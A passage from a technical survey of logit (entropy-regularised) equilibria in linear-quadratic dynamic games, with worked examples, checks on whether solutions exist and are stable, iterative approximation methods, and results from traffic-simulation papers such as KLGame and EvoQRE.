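The matrix $A$ gives the next state if nobody acts, $B^j$ gives the effect of player $j$'s action, and $w_t$ is a normal disturbance with mean zero. At each step player $i$ pays

$$c^i(s,a)=\tfrac12 s^\top C^is+d^{i\top}s+\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{N}a^{j\top}R^{ij}a^j ,$$

where $\top$ turns a column into a row. The matrix $C^i$ sets the cost of the state and $R^{ij}$ the cost to player $i$ of player $j$'s action. The vector $d^i$ moves the player's target away from zero. For example, someone who wants a single number $s$ to be near 1 pays $\tfrac12(s-1)^2$, which is $\tfrac12s^2-s$ plus a constant, so $C=1$ and $d=-1$. None of the quadratic terms can be negative, and $R^{ii}$ is *positive definite*, meaning that any action other than zero costs the player something.

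### One step backward

Suppose that player $i$'s continuation cost at time $t+1$ is quadratic:

$$V_{t+1}^i(s)=\tfrac12 s^\top Z_{t+1}^is+z_{t+1}^{i\top}s+n_{t+1}^i .$$

The matrix $Z$ determines how fast future costs rise as the state moves away from its best value, the vector $z$ determines where that best value lies, and $n$ is a constant. This form holds after the last step, when no costs remain and all three are zero.

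Player $i$ now averages over the disturbance and the other players' actions. Let $\mu_t^j$ be the mean action of player $j$. The expected cost of an action $a$ is then

$$\bar Q_t^i(s,a)=\tfrac12a^\top M_t^ia+a^\top B^{i\top}\Big[Z_{t+1}^i\Big(As+\sum_{j\ne i}B^j\mu_t^j\Big)+z_{t+1}^i\Big]+\text{terms without }a,$$

with $M_t^i=R^{ii}+B^{i\top}Z_{t+1}^iB^i$. The others' variances appear only in the terms without $a$, which cancel in the logit rule. What remains is the exponential of a quadratic, so the action has a normal distribution with covariance

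$$\Sigma_t^i=\tau_i\,(M_t^i)^{-1}.$$

Its mean is the action that minimises $\bar Q_t^i$. Writing this mean as $\mu_t^i=-K_t^is-\kappa_t^i$ gives two sets of linear equations, one for the *feedback gains* $K$ and one for the offsets $\kappa$:

$$M_t^iK_t^i+B^{i\top}Z_{t+1}^i\sum_{j\ne i}B^jK_t^j=B^{i\top}Z_{t+1}^iA,$$

$$M_t^i\kappa_t^i+B^{i\top}Z_{t+1}^i\sum_{j\ne i}B^j\kappa_t^j=B^{i\top}z_{t+1}^i .$$

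The players' equations are coupled, because each player's best action depends on what the others do on average. Once they are solved, the mean next state is $F_ts+b_t$, with $F_t=A-\sum_jB^jK_t^j$ and $b_t=-\sum_jB^j\kappa_t^j$. Substituting the policies into the cost gives another quadratic, with

$$Z_t^i=C^i+\sum_jK_t^{j\top}R^{ij}K_t^j+F_t^\top Z_{t+1}^iF_t,$$

$$z_t^i=d^i+\sum_jK_t^{j\top}R^{ij}\kappa_t^j+F_t^\top\big(z_{t+1}^i+Z_{t+1}^ib_t\big).$$

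These are coupled Riccati equations, and repeating the step solves the game. With a discount factor, $\beta Z_{t+1}^i$ and $\beta z_{t+1}^i$ replace $Z_{t+1}^i$ and $z_{t+1}^i$ throughout. The errors and entropy versions of the continuation cost differ only in the constant $n$, so they give the same policies.

Mehr and colleagues instead derive the normal policy from the fact that a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance. The derivation above doesn't assume that anyone's policy is normal or linear. A player's response is normal whatever policies the other players use, as long as the other players' actions have finite variances. So if the gain equations have exactly one solution at every step, the game has no other equilibrium with finite variances.

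### Three steps by hand

In a simple example, two players push a number $s$ towards zero over three steps. The next state is $s+a^1+a^2$ plus a disturbance, player $i$'s loss per step is $(s^2+(a^i)^2)/2$, and both players have temperature $\tau$. The players are symmetric, so they have the same $Z$ and $K$, and the gain equation becomes $(1+Z)K+ZK=Z$, or $K=Z/(1+2Z)$.

At the last step the action affects only its own cost, so its mean is zero and its variance is $\tau$. The remaining cost is $s^2/2$ plus a constant, so $Z_3=1$.

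At the second step, if the other player's mean action is $m$, an action $a$ costs $a^2/2+(s+a+m)^2/2$ plus a constant. This equals $\big(a+\tfrac{s+m}{2}\big)^2$ plus terms without $a$, so the action is normal with mean $-(s+m)/2$ and variance $\tau/2$. Both players have the same mean, so $m=-(s+m)/2$, which gives $m=-s/3$. The state then moves to $s/3$ on average. Adding this step's state cost, the player's own action cost and the cost of the next state gives $\tfrac12s^2(1+\tfrac19+\tfrac19)$, so $Z_2=11/9$.

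| Step | $Z$ from the step after | Gain $K$ | Action variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $\tau$ |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | $\tau/2$ |
| 1 | 11/9 | 11/31 | $9\tau/20=0.45\tau$ |

We can check the first step at $s=3.1$, where the gain of 11/31 gives each player a mean action of −1.1. If one player keeps this mean, the other minimises $a^2/2+\tfrac{11}{9}(2+a)^2/2$, whose slope is zero when $\tfrac{20}{9}a=-\tfrac{22}{9}$, or $a=-1.1$. The mean state goes from 3.1 to 0.9 and then to 0.3.

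The preprint by Mehr and colleagues has an error that shows up in the same game. They write the linear cost as $\tfrac12l^\top s$, so half of $l$ should enter the recursion for $z$ at every step. Their printed recursion starts from all of $l$ at the last step and adds none of it earlier. This has no effect when $l=0$. But if both players want the state to be 1 instead of 0, they should on average do nothing when it is already 1. Under the printed equations, they do nothing on average when the state is 2 at the second step and 4/11 at the first. *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the target's linear terms at every step.

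### The same mean actions at every temperature

Temperature appears only in the covariance of these policies. The equations for $K$, $\kappa$, $Z$ and $z$ are the same as in the game between perfect optimisers, so at every temperature the players' mean actions in each state are those of the ordinary feedback Nash equilibrium. This holds even if one player is much noisier than the other. Because the dynamics are linear, the average path of the state is also the same.

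Quadratic costs have this effect for three reasons. A quadratic is symmetric about its minimum, so a player's errors on either side of the best action balance out. The other players' noise adds the same amount to the expected cost of every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. Later noise also adds the same amount to the continuation cost of every state, so it gives players no reason to steer towards one state rather than another.

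The matrix $M_t^i$ determines how much an error raises player $i$'s cost: missing the best action by $e$ adds $\tfrac12e^\top M_t^ie$. At the last step of the example, an error only wastes effort. At the first step it also pushes the state off course, which both players must then correct, so the variance of the action falls to $0.45\tau$. When an action has several components, the noise is largest in the directions where errors add the least cost. If an error in steering adds 100 times as much cost as an equal error in acceleration, the steering noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the acceleration noise.

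However, $M_t^i$ does not depend on the state, so a driver in an LQG game is as unsteady beside another car as on an empty road. This is a serious limitation for modelling traffic.

Similar results hold for single decision makers. *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning* (2018) finds that, in continuous time, the mean of the best policy does not depend on temperature, while its variance is proportional to it. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that, in discrete time, such a policy is the best of all admissible policies, including nonlinear and non-normal ones. *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Linear-Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Games in Regime-Switching Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a leader-follower game, raising both temperatures from 1 to 6 hardly changed the mean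 actions but greatly increased their variance.

### Changes that move the mean

*Bounds on actions* remove the symmetry, as in the Cournot game. *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Regime-Switching Stochastic Control* (2026) derives a normal policy from a quadratic objective and actions that can take any real value, and both assumptions matter. Suppose actions in the three-step game must lie between −1 and 1. At the second step with $s=2.4$, each player's Nash action is −0.8, which the bounds allow. At $\tau=0.5$, the bound at −1 cuts off 43% of each player's bell curve, so the mean action is only −0.57 and the average next state is 1.26 instead of 0.8. At earlier steps the continuation cost is no longer quadratic, so the exact recursion stops working.

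Non-quadratic costs can move the mean action in two ways. First, errors in one direction can cost more than errors in the other. If an error of size $x$ costs $x^2/2$ below the best action and $2x^2$ above it, the most likely action is still the best one, but at $\tau=1$ the mean is 0.40 lower. Second, noise in the other player's action can change which action is best. Suppose a player in state $s=1$ pays $a^2/2$ for acting and a quarter of the fourth power of the next state. If the other player always chooses zero, the best action is −0.32. If the other player's action has mean zero and variance 0.5, the best action is −0.62, because the variance adds more to the expected cost when the expected next state is farther from zero.

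*Risk aversion* makes the other players' noise matter even when costs are quadratic. As in the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, a player with risk aversion $\theta$ evaluates an uncertain cost as $\tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb E\,e^{\theta\,\text{cost}}$. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that a single controller of this type must recompute its gains whenever the variance of the disturbances changes. The same applies to a player in a game, where the other players' errors are also disturbances.

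At the second step of the example, if the next state has variance $v$ for a given action, risk aversion multiplies that state's quadratic cost by $1/(1-\theta v)$. With $\theta=1$, $\tau=0.5$ and no other disturbance, solving for the players' noise and gains together gives a gain of 0.360 instead of 0.333. The gain returns to 1/3 as the temperature falls to zero. If $\theta v$ reaches 1, every action has an infinite cost, so strong risk aversion and large noise can leave the model without a solution. *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents* (Wang, Mehr and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of risk aversion in dynamic games and approximates the equilibrium with an iterative algorithm.

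The result also requires a flat base measure. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a normal base measure adds terms to the gain equations that generally shift the mean.

### How action noise reaches the state

As the temperature $\tau$ rises, individual paths spread further around the same average path. In the three-step game, the players' noise adds $0.9\tau$ to the variance of the second state and $1.1\tau$ to the variance of the third, on top of the effect of the disturbances.

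Actions can also make the disturbances larger, as when hard braking on a wet road makes the car's response less predictable. *Nash Bounds for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Games with Continuous Types* (Liu, 2026) studies this effect in continuous time, for large populations in which each player responds to a prescribed average state. A coefficient $D$ sets how strongly an action affects the random part of the player's motion. The policy is again normal with a mean that does not depend on temperature. Its variance is $\tau/(R+D^2Z)$, where $Z$ is again the curvature of the continuation cost, so players randomize less when their actions create more disturbance. Even so, the variance of the state rises linearly with temperature.

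Suppose that at the second step of the three-step game, an action $a$ moves the state by $a(1+D\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is an independent standard normal draw. This adds $D^2a^2/2$ to the expected cost, which remains quadratic, so the mean rule survives. Raising $D$ from 0 to 1 for both players lowers the gain from 1/3 to 1/4 at every temperature, and the action variance from $\tau/2$ to $\tau/3$. But the randomness in the response doubles the variance that each player's action noise adds to the next state, from $\tau/3$ to $2\tau/3$, which is more than the $\tau/2$ it added when $D=0$.

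In Liu's model, unlike in the three-step game, action noise has no effect on the state when $D=0$. The continuous-time equations average over a player's actions at every instant, so independent errors cancel. Suppose a driver draws a new acceleration ten times a second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. After one second, these errors give the speed a standard deviation of 0.16 metres per second. With a hundred draws a second, it would be 0.05, and it approaches zero as the draws become more frequent.

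This assumes the action variance stays the same as the steps get shorter. If a modeller halves the time step and the cost per step but keeps the temperature the same, the action variance roughly doubles, and the effect on speed does not shrink. A modeller therefore has to report the time step with any estimated temperature.

### Checks before using the solution

The gain equations must have a unique solution at every step, so the matrix formed by stacking them for all players must be invertible. This matrix has the $M_t^i$ on its diagonal and the blocks $B^{i\top}Z_{t+1}^iB^j$ elsewhere. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, note that no known condition on the game's parameters guarantees invertibility in general. Huang and colleagues note that positive definite costs guarantee it for a single controller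 but not for a game, and their algorithm stops and reports failure if the matrix is singular.

A small game shows how this can happen. The state has two coordinates, and each player moves one of them, so the next state is $(s_1+a^1,\,s_2+a^2)$. Each pays half the square of their own action. For the final state, player 1 pays $\tfrac12[(s_1+2s_2)^2+s_2^2]$ and player 2 pays $\tfrac12[(2s_1+s_2)^2+s_1^2]$, which are both positive definite. Their conditions for the best mean actions are

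$$2\mu^1+2\mu^2=-s_1-2s_2,\qquad 2\mu^1+2\mu^2=-2s_1-s_2 .$$

These contradict each other unless $s_1=s_2$, so the game has no equilibrium. Adding noise does not create one, because the equations for the means are the same at every temperature.

A nearly singular matrix is also a warning sign. If each player's action weight rises from 1 to 1.01, the equations have a solution, but the mean actions in state (1, 0) are about 50 and −50. The matrix's condition number, which measures how strongly a solution magnifies small changes, is therefore worth checking along with its invertibility.

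Every $M_t^i=R^{ii}+B^{i\top}Z_{t+1}^iB^i$ must also be positive definite. Otherwise the normal density does not exist, because some large actions have no higher cost than small ones. The costs assumed at the start of this section guarantee this condition, but it can fail when a player benefits from moving the state away from zero, as a driver does when gaining distance from another car.

Solving the gain equations alone does not detect this failure. Suppose that in the three-step game player 2's cost is instead $\tfrac12(a^2)^2-\tfrac32s^2$, where $a^2$ is player 2's action. At the second step, the equations give mean actions of $s$ for player 1 and $-3s$ for player 2. But player 2's $M$ is $1-3=-2$, so $-3s$ is the response that maximizes player 2's cost, and player 2 could lower the cost without limit by choosing larger actions in either direction.

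On long horizons, a user should check that the early gains converge and keep the state stable. With constant gains, the average state returns to its target from every starting point only if all eigenvalues of $F=A-\sum_jB^jK^j$ have absolute value below 1. In the symmetric example, the gains converge to 0.355, barely above the 11/31 of the first step, and $F$ is 0.289, well below 1.

Other games have several possible limits. In an example from Salizzoni and colleagues, a single-number state grows fivefold at each step if nobody acts. Both players pay $s^2/2$ for the state, but acting costs player 2 twice as much as player 1. Keeping the factor of one half in all the costs, the game has three stationary equilibria:

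| Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Action variance of player 1 | Action variance of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.70 | 0.10 | $0.04\tau$ | $0.33\tau$ |
| 2.21 | 2.46 | $0.13\tau$ | $0.06\tau$ |
| 0.22 | 4.57 | $0.48\tau$ | $0.02\tau$ |

In the first and last equilibria, one player supplies nearly all the control effort, and that player's actions also vary much less than the other's. The cost of the final state determines which player this is. If both players give the final state the same weight as any other state, the backward recursion converges to the equilibrium in the first row. If player 2's weight on the final state is ten times as large, the recursion converges to the one in the last row. The middle equilibrium is a saddle point, which the recursion approaches only from exceptional final costs.

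All three equilibria exist at every temperature. In games with bounded costs, enough noise leaves only one equilibrium, but here more noise widens the distributions without changing how the players' means respond to each other.

In simulations of random games, Salizzoni and colleagues found that the recursion always converged when the state was a single number, but less often as the state gained dimensions. When it didn't converge, it sometimes settled into a repeating cycle of gains and sometimes kept changing without any pattern. They proved that playing a cycle's policies in order is an equilibrium and keeps the state stable. But in one cycle of five policies, one policy gave $F$ a largest eigenvalue of absolute value 3.2. A controller that recomputes the game at every step and applies only the first policy of each solution could keep applying that one, and the state would then grow without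 limit.

Huang and colleagues give explicit conditions under which the recursion converges geometrically to a stable solution. One condition is that the state shrinks when nobody acts. The symmetric example fails this condition because its state stays constant, yet its gains settle within three steps. The conditions therefore guarantee convergence when they hold, but the recursion may still converge when they fail, and a user then has to run it and inspect $F$ directly.

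## Approximating the equilibrium in nonlinear games

Few traffic games are linear-quadratic, because turning and tyre slip make the dynamics nonlinear, and a collision penalty that matters only at close range is not quadratic. The usual remedy is to solve a series of LQG games, each approximating the real game near one trajectory. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) developed this method for ordinary Nash equilibria, and Mehr and colleagues adapted it to the ECE.

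### Repeated linear-quadratic approximation

The procedure has six steps:

1. Guess a policy for each player (setting every action to zero will do) and simulate the game without noise. This gives a trajectory of states $\bar s_t$ and actions $\bar a_t$.
2. Linearise the dynamics around the trajectory. If $\delta s$ and $\delta a$ are small departures from it, then $\delta s_{t+1}\approx A_t\,\delta s_t+\sum_j B_t^j\,\delta a_t^j$, where the matrices contain the derivatives of the dynamics.
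3. Replace each player's cost with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at each point of the trajectory.
4. Solve the resulting LQG game backward for the gains $K$ and offsets $\kappa$.
5. Simulate the real game with the actions $\bar a_t^i-K_t^i\,\delta s_t-\eta\,\kappa_t^i$, where the step size $\eta$ is at most 1. Mehr and colleagues start with $\eta=1$ and halve it until the new trajectory is close enough to the old one.
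6. Repeat from step 2 until the trajectory stops changing. Then sample each action from a normal distribution around the final policy, with covariance $\tau_i(M_t^i)^{-1}$.

In the previous section's example with a fourth-power cost, a player in state 1 who takes action $a$ moves to $1+a$ and pays $a^2/2+(1+a)^4/4$. Starting from $a=0$ with full steps, the method gives −0.25, −0.314 and then −0.318. The last value is the best action to three decimals. The cost's curvature there is 2.40, so the action variance is $0.42\tau$.

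The action cost must also be expanded around the current action, which adds a linear term $\bar a\,\delta a$. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues include this term, but the printed equations of Mehr and colleagues omit it. Taken literally, their equations penalize a player for changing its action between iterations but not for the action itself. In the example, the method would then move gradually towards −1, the action that brings the state to zero when effort is ignored.

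The method is fast. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used it to solve an intersection game with two cars and a pedestrian, described by 14 state variables, in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. The computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of players times the cube of the number of state variables.

The method uses temperature only in its last step, so it returns the same mean trajectory at every temperature. In a nonlinear game, the mean trajectory of the exact equilibrium usually changes with temperature. In the example, noise with variance 0.5 in the second player's action moves the first player's best action to −0.62, but the method still gives −0.32 because it linearises around the second player's mean action and ignores the spread. The result is a local Gaussian approximation around one trajectory, which is most reliable when the noise is small compared with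 the distance over which the costs change shape.

### Signs of failure

Even a convex cost can make the iteration cycle. If a player's cost is $\sqrt{1+a^2}$, a full step takes $a$ to $-a^3$. The method alternates between 1 and −1 if it starts at 1, converges to the best action, zero, if it starts at 0.9, and diverges if it starts at 1.1. A half step from 1 reaches zero. With one player, an optimiser can choose the step size by checking that the cost falls, but in a game one player's cost may have to rise on the way to equilibrium. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a small fixed step, such as 0.01, and report that the method then typically converges, though convergence isn't guaranteed.

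Small steps can also make the method appear to have converged when it has not. With a step size of 0.01, a trajectory that is still 0.1 from its destination moves by only 0.001, which may be below the stopping tolerance. The offsets $\kappa$ are a better check, because Fridovich-Keil and colleagues prove that they are all zero at a true fixed point.

A fixed point need not be a local Nash equilibrium, even without noise. A player's best action depends on how the others will react later, and the method treats those reactions as linear. *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* calls the solutions *quasi-Nash* because ignoring the curvature of later policies makes the slopes of earlier ones slightly wrong. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024), which uses the iteration to find strategies that depend on only a few other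 players, also gives no convergence result for nonlinear games.

Non-convex costs cause a more visible failure. Suppose a driver approaches an obstacle and chooses a sideways shift $a$, at a cost of

$$\tfrac12a^2+3e^{-a^2/2}.$$

The first term penalises swerving and the second penalises closeness to the obstacle. The best shifts are 1.48 to either side, and the worst choice between them is a shift of zero, which means driving straight at the obstacle. Yet the method converges to zero if it starts at 0.5, because it solves for a point where the slope is zero without testing whether that point is a minimum. The curvature at zero is −2, so the formula gives a negative variance.

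A common fix is to add a positive constant to the curvature. With 3 added, the method moves away from the obstacle when it starts at 0.5 and finds the shift of 1.48. But the constant also reduces the variance of the noise at 1.48 from the correct $0.46\tau$ to $0.19\tau$, so a user should remove it before computing the final covariance. In a game with several steps, the constant also changes the gains, which changes the trajectory that the method finds.

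The side the driver takes depends on the starting guess. The method converges to 1.48 when started from 1 and to −1.48 when started from −1. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated hallway where three people swap places while trying to stay a metre apart. A user should start the method from many different trajectories and report every distinct solution.

### Several ways to pass

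At low temperature, the exact logit density around the obstacle has two peaks, one on each side. A single Gaussian can either cover one peak and give the other side almost no probability, or cover both and make a head-on collision the most likely outcome.

Missing a hump in one player's policy also distorts the other players' policies. *MPOGames* (So, Drews and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a one-step game that has an exact solution. Player 2 wants to reach either 1 or −1 and slightly prefers 1. Player 1 wants to end up near player 2. At $\tau=1$, player 2's exact policy is a mixture of two normal distributions centred at 0.75 and −0.75, with probabilities of about 52% and 48%. Player 1 should therefore hedge, with a mean action of about 0.03. The iterative method instead finds two solutions, one with a mean action of 0.55 for player 1 and the other with −0.55. Using the first against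 player 2's true policy raises player 1's expected cost by about 0.54.

A direct solution with several humps per player quickly requires too much computation. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) points out that $N$ players with $m$ humps each need $m^N$ evaluations at every time step. It avoids this by choosing one player as the planner and simplifying what the others know, an approach that MPOGames develops further. The planner computes several local solutions, called *modes*, such as "I merge first" and "you merge first". It assumes that the other players have already settled on one mode and believe that the planner knows which. They then follow the policies already computed for that mode, and only the planner faces uncertainty.

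The planner starts with a belief $b(z)$ about which mode $z$ the others are playing,

$$b_0(z)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\tau\sum_i V^{i,z}(s)\Big),$$

where $V^{i,z}(s)$ is player $i$'s continuation cost in mode $z$. It then multiplies each mode's probability by the density which that mode's policies gave to the actions the others just took, and rescales. Suppose one mode predicts that the other car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the other mode predicts −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An observed acceleration of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the first mode by $e\approx2.7$. At four times the temperature, the standard deviation doubles and the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

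Finally, the planner minimises its expected cost averaged over the modes. If $\mu_z$ is its best action in mode $z$ and $M_z$ is the curvature of its cost there, its mean action is

$$\Big(\sum_z b(z)M_z\Big)^{-1}\sum_z b(z)M_z\,\mu_z .$$

In the one-step game this gives almost zero, which is close to the exact answer. But averaging is safe only when the planner's own cost has a single minimum. If a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths hits the obstacle. The 2022 method of So, Stachowicz and Theodorou handles multiple modes only when they come from uncertainty about the other players, not from the planner's own cost.

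The starting belief is the least justified part of the approximation. It gives more weight to modes in which the players' total cost is low, but the definition of a logit equilibrium does not imply that players coordinate on these modes. The calculation also assumes that the planner will learn the true mode one step later, so the planner never acts to identify it.

So and colleagues tested MPOGames on two cars at one tenth scale that had to merge into one lane, with ten trials for each pairing of methods. When both cars expected the other to yield, at most one merge mode matched reality and few attempts worked:

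| Method used by both cars | Successful merges |
|---|---|
| Assume the other will go first | 0 of 10 |
| Assume the other will yield | 2 of 10 |
| Infer the most likely mode and act on it | 10 of 10 |
| MPOGames | 10 of 10 |

Inference therefore accounts for all the improvement in success. Hedging made the driving smoother, because a car that acts only on the most likely mode switches abruptly whenever the probabilities cross one half. MPOGames also worked when both cars used it, even though its assumption that the other car had settled on a mode was then false. The two modes came from starting guesses that So and colleagues chose by hand, and they leave finding all the modes of an unfamiliar game to future work.

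### Adding a learned reference policy

Starting guesses are one way to tell a solver about sensible manoeuvres. KLGame, the method of Lidard and colleagues, uses a *reference policy* $\tilde\pi$, often learned from recorded behaviour. Each player minimises

$$\mathbb E\sum_t\Big[c^i(s_t,a_t)+\tau_i\,D\big(\pi_t^i(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\tilde\pi_t^i(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

so it pays for departing from the reference. The best policy is proportional to $\tilde\pi_t^i(a\mid s)\,e^{-\bar Q_t^i(s,a)/\tau_i}$. This is the logit rule with the reference as its base measure, and $\bar Q$ includes the player's later penalties as well as its later costs.

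For linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal references, the policies are again normal. With a one-dimensional action, let $a^*$ be the best action when only costs matter, $M$ the curvature of the cost, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the reference. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{Ma^*+(\tau/\tilde\sigma^2)\,\tilde\mu}{M+\tau/\tilde\sigma^2},\qquad\text{variance}=\frac{\tau}{M+\tau/\tilde\sigma^2}.$$

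Suppose the best action is to brake at 1 metre per second squared, with $M=2$ and $\tau=1$. Drivers in the data usually hold their speed, so the reference has $\tilde\mu=0$ and $\tilde\sigma=0.5$. The policy then brakes at 0.33 on average, with variance 0.17. If the reference is much wider, with $\tilde\sigma=5$, the policy's mean is 0.98 and its variance is 0.49. As $\tilde\sigma$ grows without limit, the policy approaches the ECE, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The policy approaches the Nash policy as the temperature falls to zero, and approaches the reference as the temperature rises.

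Temperature therefore changes the mean action here, unlike in an ordinary LQG game. The errors and entropy versions also no longer agree, because the KL penalty depends on how far the mean action is from the reference mean. That distance varies with the state, so a player who counts later penalties avoids states in which it expects to depart from the reference.

Two details of the published solution need correcting. When the mean of the reference also depends linearly on the state, with gain $\tilde K$, the penalty in the recursion should contain $K-\tilde K$. The printed equation has $K+\tilde K$, which would penalise a player for following the reference exactly. In the theorem, convex costs and normal references are also sufficient for a unique equilibrium, but the gain equations must have a unique solution too. For example, if we take the previous section's two-player game without an equilibrium,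 lower the action weight from 1 to 0.5, and add references with mean zero and $\tau/\tilde\sigma^2=0.5$, we get the same contradictory gain equations.

In nonlinear games, Lidard and colleagues repeat the linear-quadratic approximation and replace the reference with a normal distribution around its peak. If the reference has several peaks, they build a tree with one branch for each and solve the game over the tree. Each branch keeps its probability under the reference, whereas the exact rule would also reduce the probability of higher-cost branches. If two manoeuvres are equally common in the data but the cost of one is 3 higher, the exact rule at $\tau=1$ gives the higher-cost one a probability of about 5%, while the tree leaves it at 50%.

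Their first experiment has two cars approaching two toll lanes. Both cars gain if they choose different lanes, but one strongly prefers lane 1, and the other starts there and incurs a penalty for crossing the lane boundary. Over 100 trials, the cars ended up in different lanes every time with KLGame, 28% of the time with the maximum-entropy game, and never with the noiseless iterative method. The cars also left the road or collided in 32% of trials with the maximum-entropy game, but never with the other two methods. KLGame's reference was a constant turn towards the empty lane, so the experiment shows how much a good reference helps.

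In the second experiment, a simulated racing car tries to overtake a rival on a model of the Thunderhill track in California. Lidard and colleagues learned an aggressive reference from two expert drivers and ran 100 races with each method:

| Policy | No collision or track exit | Overtook the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 73% | 100% |
| Reference with a safety filter | 90% | 86% |
| KLGame, overtaking reference | 85% | 96% |
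| KLGame, overtaking and following references | 95% | 92% |

The temperature had to suit the task. In one illustrated race with the overtaking reference, the car stayed behind its rival at temperature 0, overtook safely at 50, and crashed at 50,000 because it copied the reference too closely. The policy with two references used a collision check to choose between them, so its safety comes partly from that check rather than entirely from the equilibrium.

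The third experiment used 500 difficult scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. A neural network called MTR, trained to predict drivers' paths, supplied the reference. KLGame controlled one car and a standard car-following model controlled the other. KLGame collided in 45 scenes, the car-following model in about 50, and MTR alone in 60. If the methods' results were independent, the gap of 15 between KLGame and MTR would be about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller gap between KLGame and the car-following model is weaker evidence. After eight seconds, KLGame was on average 2.45 metres from the recorded path and MTR was 2.19 metres from it.

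The noiseless method and the maximum-entropy game scored the same on every measure in this experiment. This is to be expected if both cars carried out their mean actions, because the iterative approximation gives both methods the same means.

### Learning by trial and error

All these methods need derivatives of the dynamics and costs, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a simulator in which players try actions and observe the results. In EvoQRE, Pham and colleagues train simulated drivers this way. Each driver has a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of an action, and a policy that is a mixture of ten normal distributions. Training gives more probability to the distributions with higher estimated reward and moves their centres in the direction that increases it. The simulator is QCNet, a pretrained traffic-prediction network that stays fixed during training.

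The algorithm does not match the definition. The paper defines the equilibrium with the errors version, but the critic's training target uses soft values, as in the entropy version.

Pham and colleagues trained models of four-car games on the Waymo dataset for 200,000 iterations and compared the simulated driving with recordings. They also placed the simulated cars around a standard self-driving planner in nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,500 scenarios from four cities. In the table, the first score measures how unlikely the recorded actions are under each model, so lower is better. The nuPlan score measures how well the planner drives among the simulated cars.

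| Method | Surprise (bits per action) | Collisions | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoQRE | 2.83 | 1.2% | 0.847 |
| VBD, a diffusion model | 2.87 | 1.9% | 0.795 |
| GR2, which limits drivers' depth of reasoning | 2.94 | 1.4% | 0.821 |
| CCE-MASAC, which assumes perfect rationality | 3.44 | 1.1% | 0.801 |
| Imitation of recorded drivers | 3.45 | 8.4% | 0.654 |

EvoQRE's lead over VBD in the first column is smaller than the variation between training runs, but its lead over the perfectly rational model is large, which supports adding noise. The effect of temperature also supports this. The surprise was 2.88 bits at a temperature of 0.067, 2.81 at 0.1 and 2.96 at 0.5, so intermediate noise fitted best. Raising the temperature from 0.067 to 0.5 also increased the share of scenes with a near-collision (less than three seconds to impact) from 8% to 34%. This is useful for testing self-driving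 cars because near-collisions are rare in ordinary recordings.

The paper's convergence theorem provides weaker support. Under the theorem, the average KL divergence from a logit equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $\log k/k^{1/3}$ after $k$ iterations. At 200,000 iterations this factor is still 0.21, before it is multiplied by the theorem's constants. The theorem assumes that policies adapt much faster than critics, that traffic forgets its starting state at a steady rate, and that small policy changes have small effects on rewards. It also requires *weak monotonicity* near the equilibrium, which limits how strongly players' changes can reinforce each other.

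Pham and colleagues measured violations of weak monotonicity of 0.012 and compared them with a threshold of about 0.05. But the threshold is the temperature divided by twice the number of actions, so at their final temperature of 0.1, a value of 0.05 corresponds to a single action. With the 100 discretised actions they use as an example elsewhere, the threshold would be 0.0005, far below the measured violation. For continuous actions, the threshold is zero and the constants in the bound are infinite.

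There is a more basic problem with the policy update in the theorem,

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto\pi_k(a)\,e^{\eta_k Q(a)/\tau},$$

where $Q$ is estimated reward and $\eta_k$ is the step size. If $Q$ stays fixed, every update multiplies the odds of the better action again. With two actions whose rewards differ by $\tau$, the logit rule gives the better one 73%. Starting from even odds, this update gives it 99.3% once the step sizes add up to 5, and it approaches 100% from there. Raising $\pi_k(a)$ to the power $1-\eta_k$ would correct the update and make the logit policy its fixed point. The program may differ from the printed formula, because Pham and colleagues report that the trained policies were close to the logit rule applied to their own critics, with an average KL divergence of 0.023.

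Noise can also make training easier, even when it isn't meant to model people. Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025), in *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target while a moving obstacle tried to block it. The two played a zero-sum game with entropy terms. The obstacle began at a high temperature, so it moved almost at random, and the training program lowered its temperature towards zero only as the robot became able to cope.

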